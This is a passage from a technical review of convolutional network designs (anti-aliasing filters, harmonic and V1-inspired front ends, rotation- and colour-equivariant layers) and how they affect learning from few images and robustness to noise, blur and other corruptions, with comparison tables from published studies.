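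The plain network's extra training images might affect its robustness, so it would also help to match the networks' clean accuracy in a second way. For example, both networks could train on the same images, with the refiner stopped early, when its clean accuracy equals the plain network's. Stopping early could also change robustness, but if both methods gave the same result, neither side effect would be a likely explanation for it.

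No independent group appears to have published such a test, or a replication of the original, by late 2026. The closest later work examines extra layers in other settings. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses a similar arrangement on CIFAR-100, adding a head during training and measuring accuracy at the original classifier. Restricting the information passing through that head raised accuracy from 71.9% to as much as 72.9%. This suggests that the refiner's reduction to 64 features may help for reasons beyond saving parameters.

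*Improving Cross-domain Few-shot Classification with Multilayer Perceptron* (2023) studies networks that first learn from a large labelled dataset and then must recognise new classes in a different kind of image from a few examples. Adding fully connected layers improved most methods by 3% to 6% with two ResNets, and by up to 3% with a smaller CNN. Most of this benefit came from normalisation. In Kocsis and colleagues' experiments with 2,000 labels, normalisation added only about one point, while a single linear layer added more than five. The extra layers may therefore help for different reasons in the two settings. The 2023 results also concern a change in the kind of image, which differs from corruption such as noise or blur.

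## Fixed filters and anti-aliasing

The Feature Refiner adds layers with learned weights. Other researchers have added filters with fixed weights, taken from signal processing or from models of the eye and brain. Filters that reduce aliasing slightly improve accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, and in one vision transformer they also reduced the number of training images needed. Networks built from fixed cosine patterns learn well from small training sets, but their developers did not test them on common corruptions. Front ends that imitate early vision make networks more accurate on corrupted images and slightly less accurate on clean ones, but the main tests used large training sets.

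### How a strided layer causes aliasing

A CNN shrinks its feature maps, the grids of numbers that its layers produce, to save computation. A layer with a stride of 2 does this by computing an output at only every second position. Aliasing occurs when the signal changes too quickly for the remaining positions to capture. For example, suppose the signal is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1, 1. If the signal shifts by one position, the result is 0, 0, 0, 0 instead. The fastest possible alternation has become a constant whose value depends on the signal's position.

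Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with max-pooling, a common shrinking step that keeps the largest value in each small window. Zhang splits the step into two parts, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. The solution is to blur the signal between the two parts, for instance by replacing each value with a quarter of each neighbour plus half of itself. If the signal repeats at its ends, the results are:

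| | Original signal | Signal moved by one position |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Ordinary max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Max-pooling with blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

The blur makes the two outputs much more similar, though not identical. It also turns the alternating signal above into 0.5 everywhere, which is the signal's average.

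A convolutional layer could learn this blur itself if its filter covered at least two positions. A 1×1 filter can't, because it takes no input from neighbouring positions. With a weight of $w$, it turns 1, 0, 1, 0 into $w$, 0, $w$, 0, and a stride of 2 then leaves either $w$, $w$ or 0, 0. It scales high and low frequencies equally, so it can't remove the high ones. ResNets use 1×1 filters in some of their skip connections, which carry a feature map past a group of layers and add it to their output. Where the group shrinks the map, the skip connection has to shrink it too, and a 1×1 filter with a stride of 2 does so by discarding three of every four positions.

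### BlurPool

Zhang's BlurPool adds a blur to most of the layers that shrink the feature map. In ResNet-50, it raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the width of the blur. The widest of the three filters lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.4 to 73.4. Before normalization by AlexNet's error, the average error on corrupted images fell from 60.6% to 58.1%. This 2.5-point drop is much larger than the gain on clean images, so BlurPool may add some robustness beyond what the gain in clean accuracy accounts for. The improvement was largest for noise and pixelation.

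Zhang did not vary the number of training images, so these experiments do not measure data efficiency, but a test on CIFAR-10 provides indirect evidence about it. When a VGG CNN was trained without randomly shifted images, adding the blur raised its accuracy from 91.6% to 93.2%. With random shifts in the training set, accuracy went from 93.4% without the blur to 93.1% with it. Zhang describes the blur as built-in data augmentation that uses data more efficiently. As in Mei and colleagues' theory, augmentation seems to provide much the same benefit as the architectural change, at least for clean accuracy.

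### Filtering only where the network needs it

Blurring also removes useful detail. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* for blurring only immediately before a shrinking step, and only where the existing filters are too small to learn the blur. BlurPool blurs after the nonlinear step that follows a strided convolution. Vasconcelos and colleagues blur before that nonlinear step, so the high frequencies it creates remain until the next shrinking step.

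They tested each location in ResNet-50 separately. The table gives the best clean accuracy on ImageNet for each location, averaged over three runs:

| Location of the blur | Best clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.5% |
| First layer, with 7×7 filters | 76.2% |
| Max-pooling | 76.6% |
| Strided convolutions on the main path | 76.9% |
| Strided skip connections | 77.2% |
| All convolutional layers | 74.2% |

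Blurring the skip connections, whose 1×1 filters can't blur, gave the largest gain. The first layer's filters are large enough to learn a blur, and adding one there reduced accuracy. Blurring every convolutional layer reduced accuracy the most, to below 62% with the widest filters. The best design reaches 77.5% accuracy. It blurs at the max-pooling step, the strided convolutions and the strided skip connections, but not in the first layer.

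EfficientNet-B0, another CNN, has filters of at least 3×3 just before its shrinking steps, so aliasing should be less of a problem. Its accuracy rose by only about a quarter of a point, from 76.4% to 76.7%. This small gain supports the explanation based on filter size, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

### Results on corrupted images

On ImageNet-C, Vasconcelos and colleagues compare their network with Hendrycks and Dietterich's published ResNet-50. Their network has a clean error of 22.5%, against 23.9% for the ResNet-50, and a mean corruption error (mCE) of 70.0, against 76.7. Its corruption error is 12 or 13 points lower on the three kinds of noise, but 4 points higher on motion blur and pixelation.

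The two networks come from different training runs, so the filters may not be responsible for the whole difference. An earlier version of the study, *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues, 2020), includes a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained themselves without the filters. The 2021 version omits this result. Adding it changes the picture (all figures except the clean error are relative to AlexNet, and lower is better throughout):

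| | Published ResNet-50 | BlurPool | Researchers' own ResNet-50 | The same with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 23.9% | 23.0% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
| mCE | 76.7 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 73 | 69 | 68 |
| Shot noise | 82 | 74 | 71 | 70 |
| Impulse noise | 83 | 76 | 71 | 70 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| Frost | 75 | 72 | 69 | 62 |
| Fog | 66 | 63 | 50 | 50 |
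| Pixelation | 77 | 71 | 80 | 81 |
| JPEG compression | 77 | 71 | 67 | 66 |

The researchers' own unmodified ResNet-50 has an mCE of 71.4, so 5.3 points of the apparent 6.7-point improvement come from differences in training or evaluation, and only 1.4 from the filters. Against this baseline, the large gains on noise shrink to one point for each noise type, and the improvement on fog disappears. Frost accounts for about a third of the remaining improvement, and no other combination of filter locations brought the frost error below 67.

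The comparison with BlurPool has the same problem. The 2021 study presents its mCE of 70.0 as better than BlurPool's 73.4, but the study's own network without any filters also has a lower mCE than BlurPool. Relative to its own baseline, BlurPool lowers the mCE by 3.0 points, about twice as much as the newer filters do. Deciding between the two methods would require training both with the same code.

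Training for 180 passes through the data instead of 90 allows another comparison. These networks used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations to the training images. The researchers left out alterations such as contrast and brightness, which overlap with the test corruptions. Some networks also replaced the usual ReLU step with Swish, a smoother function that creates fewer high frequencies:

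| Training | Clean error: no filters | Clean error: filters | mCE: no filters | mCE: filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 passes | 23.5% | 22.5% | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| 180 passes, RandAugment | 22.8% | 21.6% | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| 180 passes, RandAugment and Swish | 21.9% | 21.2% | 66.9 | 64.9 |

The filters help in all three cases, so augmentation doesn't make them unnecessary here, unlike in Zhang's test on CIFAR-10. In Zhang's results, one point of mCE corresponds to about 0.8 points of ordinary error. At that rate, the filters lower the error on corrupted images by about 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6 points, compared with 1.0, 1.2 and 0.7 points on clean images. Most of the improvement may come from better clean accuracy, with a little added robustness in the last case. Each mCE comes from only one of three networks, the one with the median clean accuracy, so small differences are uncertain.

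The effects on individual corruptions were also inconsistent. With RandAugment, the filters no longer raised the errors on motion blur and pixelation but lowered them, from 76 to 75 and from 86 to 82. The biggest improvement was on frosted glass blur, from 90 to 84, and the errors on the three noise corruptions barely changed. The earlier pattern, in which the filters helped with noise but hurt on motion blur and pixelation, seems to come mostly from the choice of baseline.

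Another experiment removed one of 16 frequency bands at a time from the test images. The network with filters was more accurate than the unmodified one whichever band was missing. RandAugment alone improved accuracy only when the lowest frequencies were missing, and reduced it when any other band was removed. This suggests that anti-aliasing does not simply shift the network's reliance from high frequencies to low ones, as Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter did. Aliasing turns high frequencies into false low ones, so preventing it can improve features across the whole frequency range.

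### The same filters in few-shot learning

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested their filters on Meta-Dataset, a benchmark for few-shot learning, where a network first trains on many labelled images and then has to recognise new classes from a handful of examples each. The benchmark measures how well a network's features support learning from few labels, but not how well a network trains from scratch on a small dataset.

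The researchers modified SUR, a method that trains a separate ResNet-18 on each of eight image collections and combines their features. It then assigns a new image to the class whose examples have the closest average features. The modified version had an average rank of 1.65 across the test collections, where 1 would mean first place on all of them. The next best method had an average rank of 2.40, and the original SUR had 3.40.

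The improvement does not come from the filters alone. The modified version also replaces ReLU with GELU, another smooth function, and computes the first layer at every position instead of every second one. The researchers reran SUR after fixing a programming error and reported these average accuracies over 13 test collections:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SUR | 71.1% |
| GELU only | 72.6% |
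| Filters and no stride in the first layer | 73.0% to 73.5% |
| All three changes | 74.8% |

GELU alone contributes 1.6 points of the total 3.7-point gain. Together, the filters and the change in stride contribute 2.0 to 2.4 points, and no test result separates their effects.

With the original stride, adding a small blur before the first layer raised average validation accuracy from 75.3% to 77.0%, which shows that a filter can help on its own. Removing the stride instead of adding a blur raised it to 77.9%. Blurring prevents aliasing by discarding detail, while a layer without a stride keeps the detail but has to process four times as many positions. Removing the stride raised accuracy from 70.9% to 75.4% on bird photographs, which the method shrinks heavily before training, but gave no gain on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters that needs little shrinking.

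The study found that one family of changes improved both accuracy on corrupted images and few-shot learning, but in different networks. The ResNet-50 tested on corrupted images was trained on all of ImageNet, and the few-shot networks were tested only on clean images. These results do not show that the changes would also make a network trained on few images more robust to corruption.

### Anti-aliasing in a vision transformer

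Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer*, measured both data efficiency and corruption robustness with the same architecture. They argue that attention between separate patches causes aliasing much as a stride does. Their module smooths the attention output with a combination of eight fixed filters, most of them Gaussian blurs. A small learned layer sets the combination, and a normalisation step follows.

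The module's position matters here too. In Swin-T, a four-stage transformer, smoothing the attention output in the first stage raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 81.2% to 82.0%. Smoothing it in the last two stages lowered accuracy to 80.6%. Accuracy fell to 79.8% when the smoothing came after the skip connection had rejoined the main path, probably because no unblurred copy of the features remained.

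To test data efficiency, Qian and colleagues trained both versions on parts of ImageNet. The last column is an estimate, from interpolating between the plain network's results, of how much data it would need to match the smoothed one:

| Share of ImageNet | Plain Swin-T | With smoothing | Share the plain network needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42.6% | 45.8% | 12% |
| 20% | 60.9% | 63.2% | 23% |
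| 30% | 67.7% | 69.9% | 36% |
| 40% | 71.4% | 72.9% | 47% |
| 50% | 73.6% | 74.9% | Not reached |

The gain in accuracy shrinks from 3.2 to 1.3 points as the training set grows, but the saving in images stays close to 15% wherever it can be estimated. But every network made 100 passes through its training set, so networks trained on fewer images also received fewer weight updates. The module might therefore partly speed up training rather than save data. Even the smallest training set has about 128,000 images, far more than in the low-data regime.

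For the networks trained on all of ImageNet, smoothing lowered the mCE from 60.7 to 59.8. This equals about 0.7 points of ordinary error, almost the same as the 0.8-point gain on clean images. The change therefore improves both properties, but its benefit on corrupted images is no larger than the higher clean accuracy might produce. Aliasing cannot account for all of the improvement, because the filters raised clean accuracy to 81.7% and the normalisation step added the remaining 0.3 points. Qian and colleagues did not use corrupted images to test the networks trained on less data.

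### Scattering and harmonic networks

Anti-aliasing adds fixed filters to learned ones. A scattering network instead replaces the early layers with fixed wavelets, which are short wave patterns of different sizes and orientations. The wavelets extract features that change little when an object moves or bends slightly. Only the classifier on top, which can itself be a full CNN, learns from data.

A harmonic network builds each filter as a weighted sum of fixed cosine patterns, the kind JPEG compression uses, and learns the weights. A 3×3 filter needs nine patterns, from a flat one to a fine checkerboard-like one, so it has as many learned weights as an ordinary 3×3 filter.

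In *Harmonic Networks with Limited Training Samples* (Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot, 2019), the researchers trained a wide ResNet and its harmonic version on small random samples of CIFAR-10. They took the results for a scattering network with a wide ResNet on top from an earlier paper, so those samples may differ:

| Training images | Wide ResNet | Scattering and wide ResNet | Harmonic wide ResNet |
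|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.4% | 38.9% | 37.7% |
| 500 | 52.2% | 54.7% | 58.2% |
| 1,000 | 62.8% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| All 50,000 | 95.6% | 93.1% | 95.6% |

The scattering network does best with 100 images, although its lead over the harmonic network is within the variation between runs. By 1,000 images it has lost its advantage over the ordinary network, and with the full dataset it is 2.5 points behind. D'Ascoli and colleagues describe this trade-off for built-in constraints. The harmonic network doesn't have this disadvantage on the full dataset. With 1,000 images from STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the harmonic network reached 77.0%, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary network and 76.0% for the scattering network.

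The ordinary network may have done worse partly because it was poorly tuned. Brigato and colleagues' tuned wide ResNet did as well as Harmonic Networks with 500 CIFAR-10 images. But Harmonic Networks still came out ahead in the benchmark that tuned every method equally, so the evidence that cosine patterns reduce the need for training data is stronger than the evidence for most specialised methods.

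It is less clear why they do. With all nine patterns, a harmonic layer can represent every filter that an ordinary layer can. *Harmonic Convolutional Networks based on Discrete Cosine Transform* (Ulicny et al., 2020) converted a trained ResNet-50 to harmonic form without changing its accuracy. The benefit therefore has to come from training. The patterns differ in strength, so a weight change of a given size has more effect for some frequencies than for others. The first layer also normalises the response to each frequency, which prevents the low ones from dominating.

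Dropping the finest patterns limits the functions the network can represent, much as a low-pass filter does. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the network scored 67.0% with all nine patterns, 67.2% with the six coarsest and 65.9% with the three coarsest. Removing fine detail from the filters made little difference to data efficiency, at least in this network.

Neither study tested common corruptions. The closest experiment, in the 2020 paper, used photographs of toys under different lighting. Ulicny and colleagues trained networks on images from one lighting condition (bright, standard or dark) and tested them under the other two. They removed the flat pattern from the harmonic network's first layer, so adding the same amount to every pixel could not change the output. In the bright-image condition, the harmonic network's error was 10.2%, compared with 26.3% for an ordinary CNN. When both networks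 also trained with random changes in brightness and contrast, the errors were 9.4% and 17.6%.

This large gain comes from a prior that matches the change in the images. It suggests that a harmonic network could also resist the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C, but it provides little evidence about noise or blur. The researchers knew that the lighting would change and chose which pattern to remove accordingly.

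### Why one filter can help with noise and hurt with blur or fog

Two very small filters illustrate the trade-off. The first averages neighbouring pixels with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. The second subtracts each pixel from the next one. Suppose the image contains an edge where brightness jumps from 0 to 1, and consider what each filter does to the edge and to three kinds of damage:

| | Averaging filter | Difference filter |
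|---|---|---|
| Random noise with standard deviation 1 | Falls to 0.61 | Rises to 1.41 |
| Largest step or response at a sharp edge (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same at a blurred edge (0, 0.25, 0.75, 1) | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Even haze that adds 0.5 to every pixel | Stays at 0.5 | Falls to 0 |

Averaging reduces noise because random errors in neighbouring pixels partly cancel, while the difference in brightness between two large regions remains. But it further weakens edges that blur has softened. It also doesn't remove the haze, and it removes some of the fine detail that a network could have used instead. The difference filter removes the haze completely and responds strongly to edges, but it combines the noise of two pixels, and its response to an edge halves when the image is blurred.

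A deep network can partly compensate for these effects in its later layers, but it can't recover detail that a filter has removed. This is one reason to use anti-aliasing filters on only some of a network's paths.

### Front ends modelled on early vision

VOneNet puts a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, or V1, in front of an ordinary CNN. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The model consists of Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges of a particular orientation and width. Their properties come from recordings of neurons. The original version also adds random variation to imitate the unreliability of neurons.

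In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) added the RetinaBlock, a model of the stages before V1. It first subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area from each pixel and divides the result by that average. In an area with an average of 50, pixels with values of 40 and 60 become −0.2 and +0.2, and halving the light on the whole scene doesn't change these results.

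Haze is harder to correct. If it adds 100 to every pixel, the values become 140 and 160 around an average of 150, and the output shrinks from ±0.2 to about ±0.067. One of the block's pathways therefore also divides by the local contrast plus 0.3. Before this division, a filter subtracts a wide blur from a narrow one, which suppresses both very coarse and very fine patterns. If we leave out that filter for simplicity, the division gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the clear image and 0.067/0.367 = 0.18 for the hazy one, so the hazy signal is now nearly half as strong as the clear one.

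Piper and colleagues tested the V1 model, the RetinaBlock and the two together (EVNet) with a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. They removed the random variation from the V1 model, so the results depend only on its fixed processing. The figures are accuracies averaged over four runs, and the last four rows also average over severities:

| Test images | ResNet18 | With V1 model | With RetinaBlock | With both |
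|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.0% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| Three kinds of noise | 21.5% | 25.3% | 24.5% | 26.6% |
| Four kinds of blur | 16.9% | 17.5% | 18.2% | 18.8% |
| Fog | 20.7% | 23.3% | 24.3% | 25.3% |
| All 15 corruptions | 22.0% | 24.3% | 24.7% | 26.0% |

With both front ends, the network gained about 4 points on corrupted images but lost 2.3 on clean ones, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the gains. This is clearer evidence of added robustness than the anti-aliasing studies provide. However, the gains were uneven, and the V1 model improved by almost 4 points on noise but less than 1 on blur.

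The benefit also depends on the CNN behind the front end. With VGG16, the V1 model raised average corrupted accuracy only from 16.8% to 17.3%, while the combined front end raised it to 20.4%. The V1 model also lowered accuracy on frost from 18.4% to 17.5%. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes similar variation within VOneNet, whose components respond differently to different corruptions. A successor to VOneNet combines several V1 models, each suited to a particular kind of corruption or attack. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the details of the V1 model matter, so adding arbitrary striped filters may not be enough.

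Piper and colleagues trained only on the full set of 100,000 images. At that size, the front ends slightly reduce data efficiency, since the unmodified network reaches higher clean accuracy with the same data. With few images, the front ends could improve clean accuracy instead. The scattering network, which also has a fixed first stage, beat an ordinary network when trained on 100 images but lost when trained on 50,000. Training the Tiny ImageNet networks on, for example, 10, 50 and 500 images per class would show whether V1-like filters follow the same pattern.

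Push-pull convolution takes a smaller idea from V1. It pairs each filter with one of opposite polarity, which responds to dark where the first responds to light, and uses the second response to inhibit the first. A real edge should activate mainly one of the pair, while noise may activate both, in which case the responses partly cancel. This requires the two filters to differ in more than sign. If they are exact opposites of equal strength, subtracting one rectified response from the other gives the same result as a single ordinary filter. Piper and colleagues use this equivalence as a shortcut in their own model. A wider inhibiting filter would avoid the problem because it would also pick up noise from the surrounding area.

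Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov proposed a push-pull layer for CNNs in 2020, and PushPull-Net applied the idea to ResNets in 2024. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) introduced a form of inhibition for vision transformers. The push-pull designs are meant to improve robustness to corruption, and a benefit on noisy images would not by itself show that they need fewer training images.

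## Building symmetries into the network

Fixed filters build in knowledge about which patterns matter in an image, while group-equivariant networks build in knowledge about symmetry, for instance that a petal is still a petal when it is rotated or has a different colour. They apply several transformed copies of every learned filter. When the symmetry suits the task, these networks reach higher accuracy from small training sets and are more robust to the variations they were designed to handle. There is much less evidence about their robustness to noise, blur and compression, and a badly chosen symmetry lowers accuracy even on clean images.

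### One filter in four orientations

An ordinary convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations. Take a 3×3 filter with weights of 1 in its top row, 0 in the middle row and −1 in the bottom row. It responds strongly where a bright area lies above a dark one, but not where the bright area lies to the right. A group convolution applies this filter along with three copies of it, turned clockwise by 90°, 180° and 270°. Here are the responses to a patch whose top row is 1 and whose other pixels are 0, and to the same patch after a quarter turn:

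| | Filter at 0° | At 90° | At 180° | At 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Patch turned by 90° | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The quarter turn moves every response one column to the right, with the last one wrapping round to the first. A full network works as follows:

1. The first layer stores four numbers at each position, one for each orientation of the filter.
2. When the image makes a quarter turn, the grid of positions turns with it, and the four numbers at each position move along by one place. This predictable change is the equivariance.
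3. A filter in a later layer has four slices, one for each orientation in its input. To make its own rotated copies, the layer turns every slice and also moves the slices along by one place.
4. Near the end, a pooling step keeps the largest of the four numbers. That number is 3 for both patches, so the output no longer depends on quarter turns.

In the first layer, four rotated copies of each filter share nine weights, whereas four separate filters would need 36. A training image with a horizontal edge adjusts all four copies at once, so the network can detect vertical edges without separate examples of them. However, equivariant networks need more computation. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (Lengyel and van Gemert, 2021) compared two small networks with about 25,000 weights each, and the equivariant one needed about four times as many multiplications.

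### Accuracy from small training sets

Randomly rotated handwritten digits are the ideal case, because the data really has the symmetry built into the network. With 12,000 training images, the four-rotation network had an error of 2.2%, against 5.2% for the ordinary network. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)*, report a similar drop with different networks, from 2.9% to 1.0% with four rotations and 0.8% with sixteen. They also trained every network on randomly rotated copies of the digits, so the built-in symmetry helped even with augmentation, whereas in Mei and colleagues' theory augmentation makes it redundant.

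Symmetry explains only part of the improvement. Weiler and Cesa's method builds filters from smooth ring-shaped patterns and leaves out frequencies too high for the pixel grid. A network with these filters but no rotations had an error of 2.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's.

The symmetry is only approximate in ordinary photographs, which are usually upright. Edges and textures still occur in every direction, so Weiler and Cesa built eight rotations into the first part of a wide ResNet, four into the middle and none into the last part. All three parts also had mirror symmetry. They trained on the 5,000 labelled photographs of STL-10:

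| Network | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wide ResNet | 11 million | 12.7% |
| Mirror symmetry only | 10 million | 11.2% |
| Mirror symmetry and rotations, narrower | 4.2 million | 10.6% |
| Mirror symmetry and rotations | 12 million | 9.8% |

The equivariant networks stayed ahead when the researchers reduced the training set further. The researchers used the training settings from an earlier paper on the ordinary network without retuning them. This makes the result more convincing than the many comparisons Brigato and colleagues found in which only the new method had been tuned.

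Sharing more weights can further reduce the data needed. In the table of filter responses, the numbers for 0° and 180° are exact opposites, so later filters receive redundant inputs and tend to learn the same pattern several times. Lengyel and van Gemert found that this redundancy grows during training. They therefore gave each filter a single spatial pattern, with a separate scaling factor for each orientation and input channel. On 20% of CIFAR-10, or 10,000 images, this separable version had an error of 13.43%, versus 14.20% for the ordinary equivariant network.

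Both of those networks are equivariant, so the difference of 0.8 points measures only the benefit of the extra sharing. The closest non-equivariant comparison is a ResNet44 that had 13.10% error after training on all 50,000 images without augmentation. If the 20% experiment also used no augmentation, which the paper does not specify, the separable network came close to that error with a fifth of the data. But Lengyel and van Gemert could not reproduce the 9.45% error that an earlier paper reported for the same ResNet44, so their baseline may be weak.

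### Sharing features across colours

In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023), Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues applied the same idea to hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel. Their layers use three copies of each filter, spaced 120° apart in hue. A hue shift of 120° swaps the colour channels, so red becomes green, green becomes blue and blue becomes red. A filter that learns the shape of a red petal can then detect the same shape in green or blue.

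A test with coloured digits shows how this reduces the need for training data. The 30 classes were the ten digits in each of three colours, and the 1,514 training images were spread very unevenly among them. The hue-equivariant network reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary one, and the gains were largest on the rarest classes. If the training set contains few blue sevens, the hue-equivariant network can learn the shape from red ones. Two networks that ignored colour scored 24% and 29% because they could recognise a seven but not its colour.

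Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, trained hue-equivariant networks and an ordinary CNN on different amounts of data, up to 60,000 coloured digits. The hue-equivariant networks' advantage grew as the training set shrank. With all 60,000 digits, the ordinary CNN was slightly better on hues like those in its training set, with an error of 1.54% against 1.79%.

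The benefit is less consistent on small sets of photographs. Lengyel and colleagues report a small gain in clean accuracy on STL-10, from 83.8% to 84.2%. When Yang and colleagues tested the same kind of layer on STL-10, it raised the error from 18.6% to 24.3%, and their improved version also did worse than the ordinary network. The improved version did reduce the error in classifying cat and dog breeds, from 31.5% to 27.4%.

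### Protection against the built-in variation

A built-in symmetry should protect a network from the variation it describes. Lengyel and colleagues tested this by shifting the hue of test images by up to 180° in either direction. "Jitter" in the table means random colour changes during training, and the shifted results are averages over all the hue shifts:

| Network | Flowers: original | Flowers: shifted | CIFAR-10: original | CIFAR-10: shifted | STL-10: original | STL-10: shifted |
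|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 93.7% | 85.3% | 83.8% | 67.6% |
| Hue-equivariant | 68.2% | 33.3% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary with jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| Hue-equivariant with jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 84.0% |

Without jitter, the two networks are about equally accurate on the original images, but the hue-equivariant one is far more accurate on shifted images. The gap is 20 points on flowers, which higher accuracy on the original images can't explain.

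However, the protection is uneven. On flowers, accuracy peaks at shifts of −120°, 0° and 120°, the three shifts built into the network, and drops sharply between them. Training with jitter raises accuracy between the peaks, and a hue-equivariant network needs only mild jitter because the gaps are narrow. But jitter also gives an ordinary network most of the protection, and on flowers it protects far more than the built-in symmetry alone. When both networks train with jitter, the symmetry adds five points of accuracy on flowers and less than one on the other two datasets.

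The protection also depends on the last of the four steps above, pooling over hues. When Lengyel and colleagues removed it, the network responded to hue shifts just like an ordinary ResNet. Equivariance means that a hue shift rearranges the features predictably, but without pooling, the classifier can still treat a red petal and a blue one differently.

A symmetry must also closely match the real variation. Lengyel and colleagues' method becomes inexact with more than three hues. For example, rotating pure red by 60° gives two thirds red, two thirds green and minus one third blue, but a pixel cannot hold a negative value. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by shifting the hue of the image instead of the filter. On digits with unfamiliar hues, their three-hue network had an error of 1.8%, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary CNN.

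Yang and colleagues also tested a variation that arises in practice. Hospitals stain and scan tissue samples differently, so the colours vary in strength. They trained networks on images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another:

| Network | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 28.9% |
| Hue-equivariant (Lengyel and colleagues' design) | 28.8% |
| Saturation-equivariant | 16.1% |
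| Hue- and saturation-equivariant | 19.1% |

Saturation is the strength of a colour. Building saturation symmetry into the network nearly halved the error, while building in hue symmetry alone made almost no difference. The results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points for the ordinary network, but they fit the view that a symmetry protects mainly against the variation it encodes. The training set had more than 300,000 images, so this is evidence about robustness, not data efficiency.

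Likewise, training that helps with noise and blur does not necessarily help with colour. The augmentation method AugMix did well on common corruptions in Mintun and colleagues' tests, but it raised an ordinary network's accuracy on hue-shifted flowers only from 13.4% to 16.0%.

### Noise, blur and compression

A rotation or a hue shift can be undone, and doing two in a row gives another of the same kind, so a layer can list all the transformed copies of a filter. Noise, blur and JPEG compression are not symmetries in this sense, because noise differs in every image and the other two destroy detail that can't be recovered exactly. Brightness and contrast changes are closer to symmetries, but only until pixels reach pure black or white.

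Pooling over orientations can even make noise more of a problem. Suppose a blank patch contains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 3×3 filter above, followed by a ReLU, gives an average response of about 0.5 to this patch. The largest of the four rotated responses averages about 1.4, nearly half of the 3 that a clean edge produces. This is a disadvantage of the symmetry only when direction is informative, because pooling then discards information that helps distinguish an edge from noise. When direction is irrelevant, an ordinary network also has to detect edges in every direction, so it has the same problem.

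One study appears to answer the question directly, but it measures something else. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, trained several CNNs on CIFAR-10 and tested them on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Their main design replaces the first layer with parallel branches, one with ordinary convolution and one with four-rotation group convolution. A larger version adds a third branch that processes the image at several sizes, and another design applies the different kinds of layer in sequence. These are the accuracies at the weakest of four perturbation strengths:

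| Network | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | JPEG compression | All 19 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 5.4% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| With rotation branch | 14.7% | 13.2% | 17.4% | 13.6% |
| With rotation and scale branches | 1.8% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Layers in sequence | 1.8% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 2.8% |

Most of these networks score below the 10% expected by chance, which corruption alone would not normally cause. The researchers also applied an adversarial attack to the corrupted images, and at the strongest setting no network averaged above 0.3%. The results therefore show how well the networks withstand an attack on already corrupted images, not how accurate they are under corruption alone.

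These results are mixed even as evidence about attacks. The rotation branch beat the ordinary CNN on all 19 corruptions at the weakest setting, but adding scale equivariance made the network worse than the ordinary one, although the version with both branches had been the most resistant to attack on uncorrupted images. If symmetry itself were protective, adding a second one should not have reversed the benefit.

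In *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning*, Bhardwaj, McClinton and colleagues (2023) tested two networks with almost the same clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, without an attack. Both are ResNet-50s, so the equivariance comes from training, not architecture. Ordinary training teaches a network to give an image and its altered copies the same label, which makes its features roughly invariant to the alterations. For the equivariant network, the researchers added one penalty that makes the effect of a crop or colour change on the features predictable, and another that spreads the features of different images apart.

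Clean accuracy was 75.17% for the invariant network and 74.96% for the equivariant one. On ImageNet-C, the equivariant network had an mCE of 81, compared with 84.5 for the invariant network, and was more accurate on every corruption in the published results.

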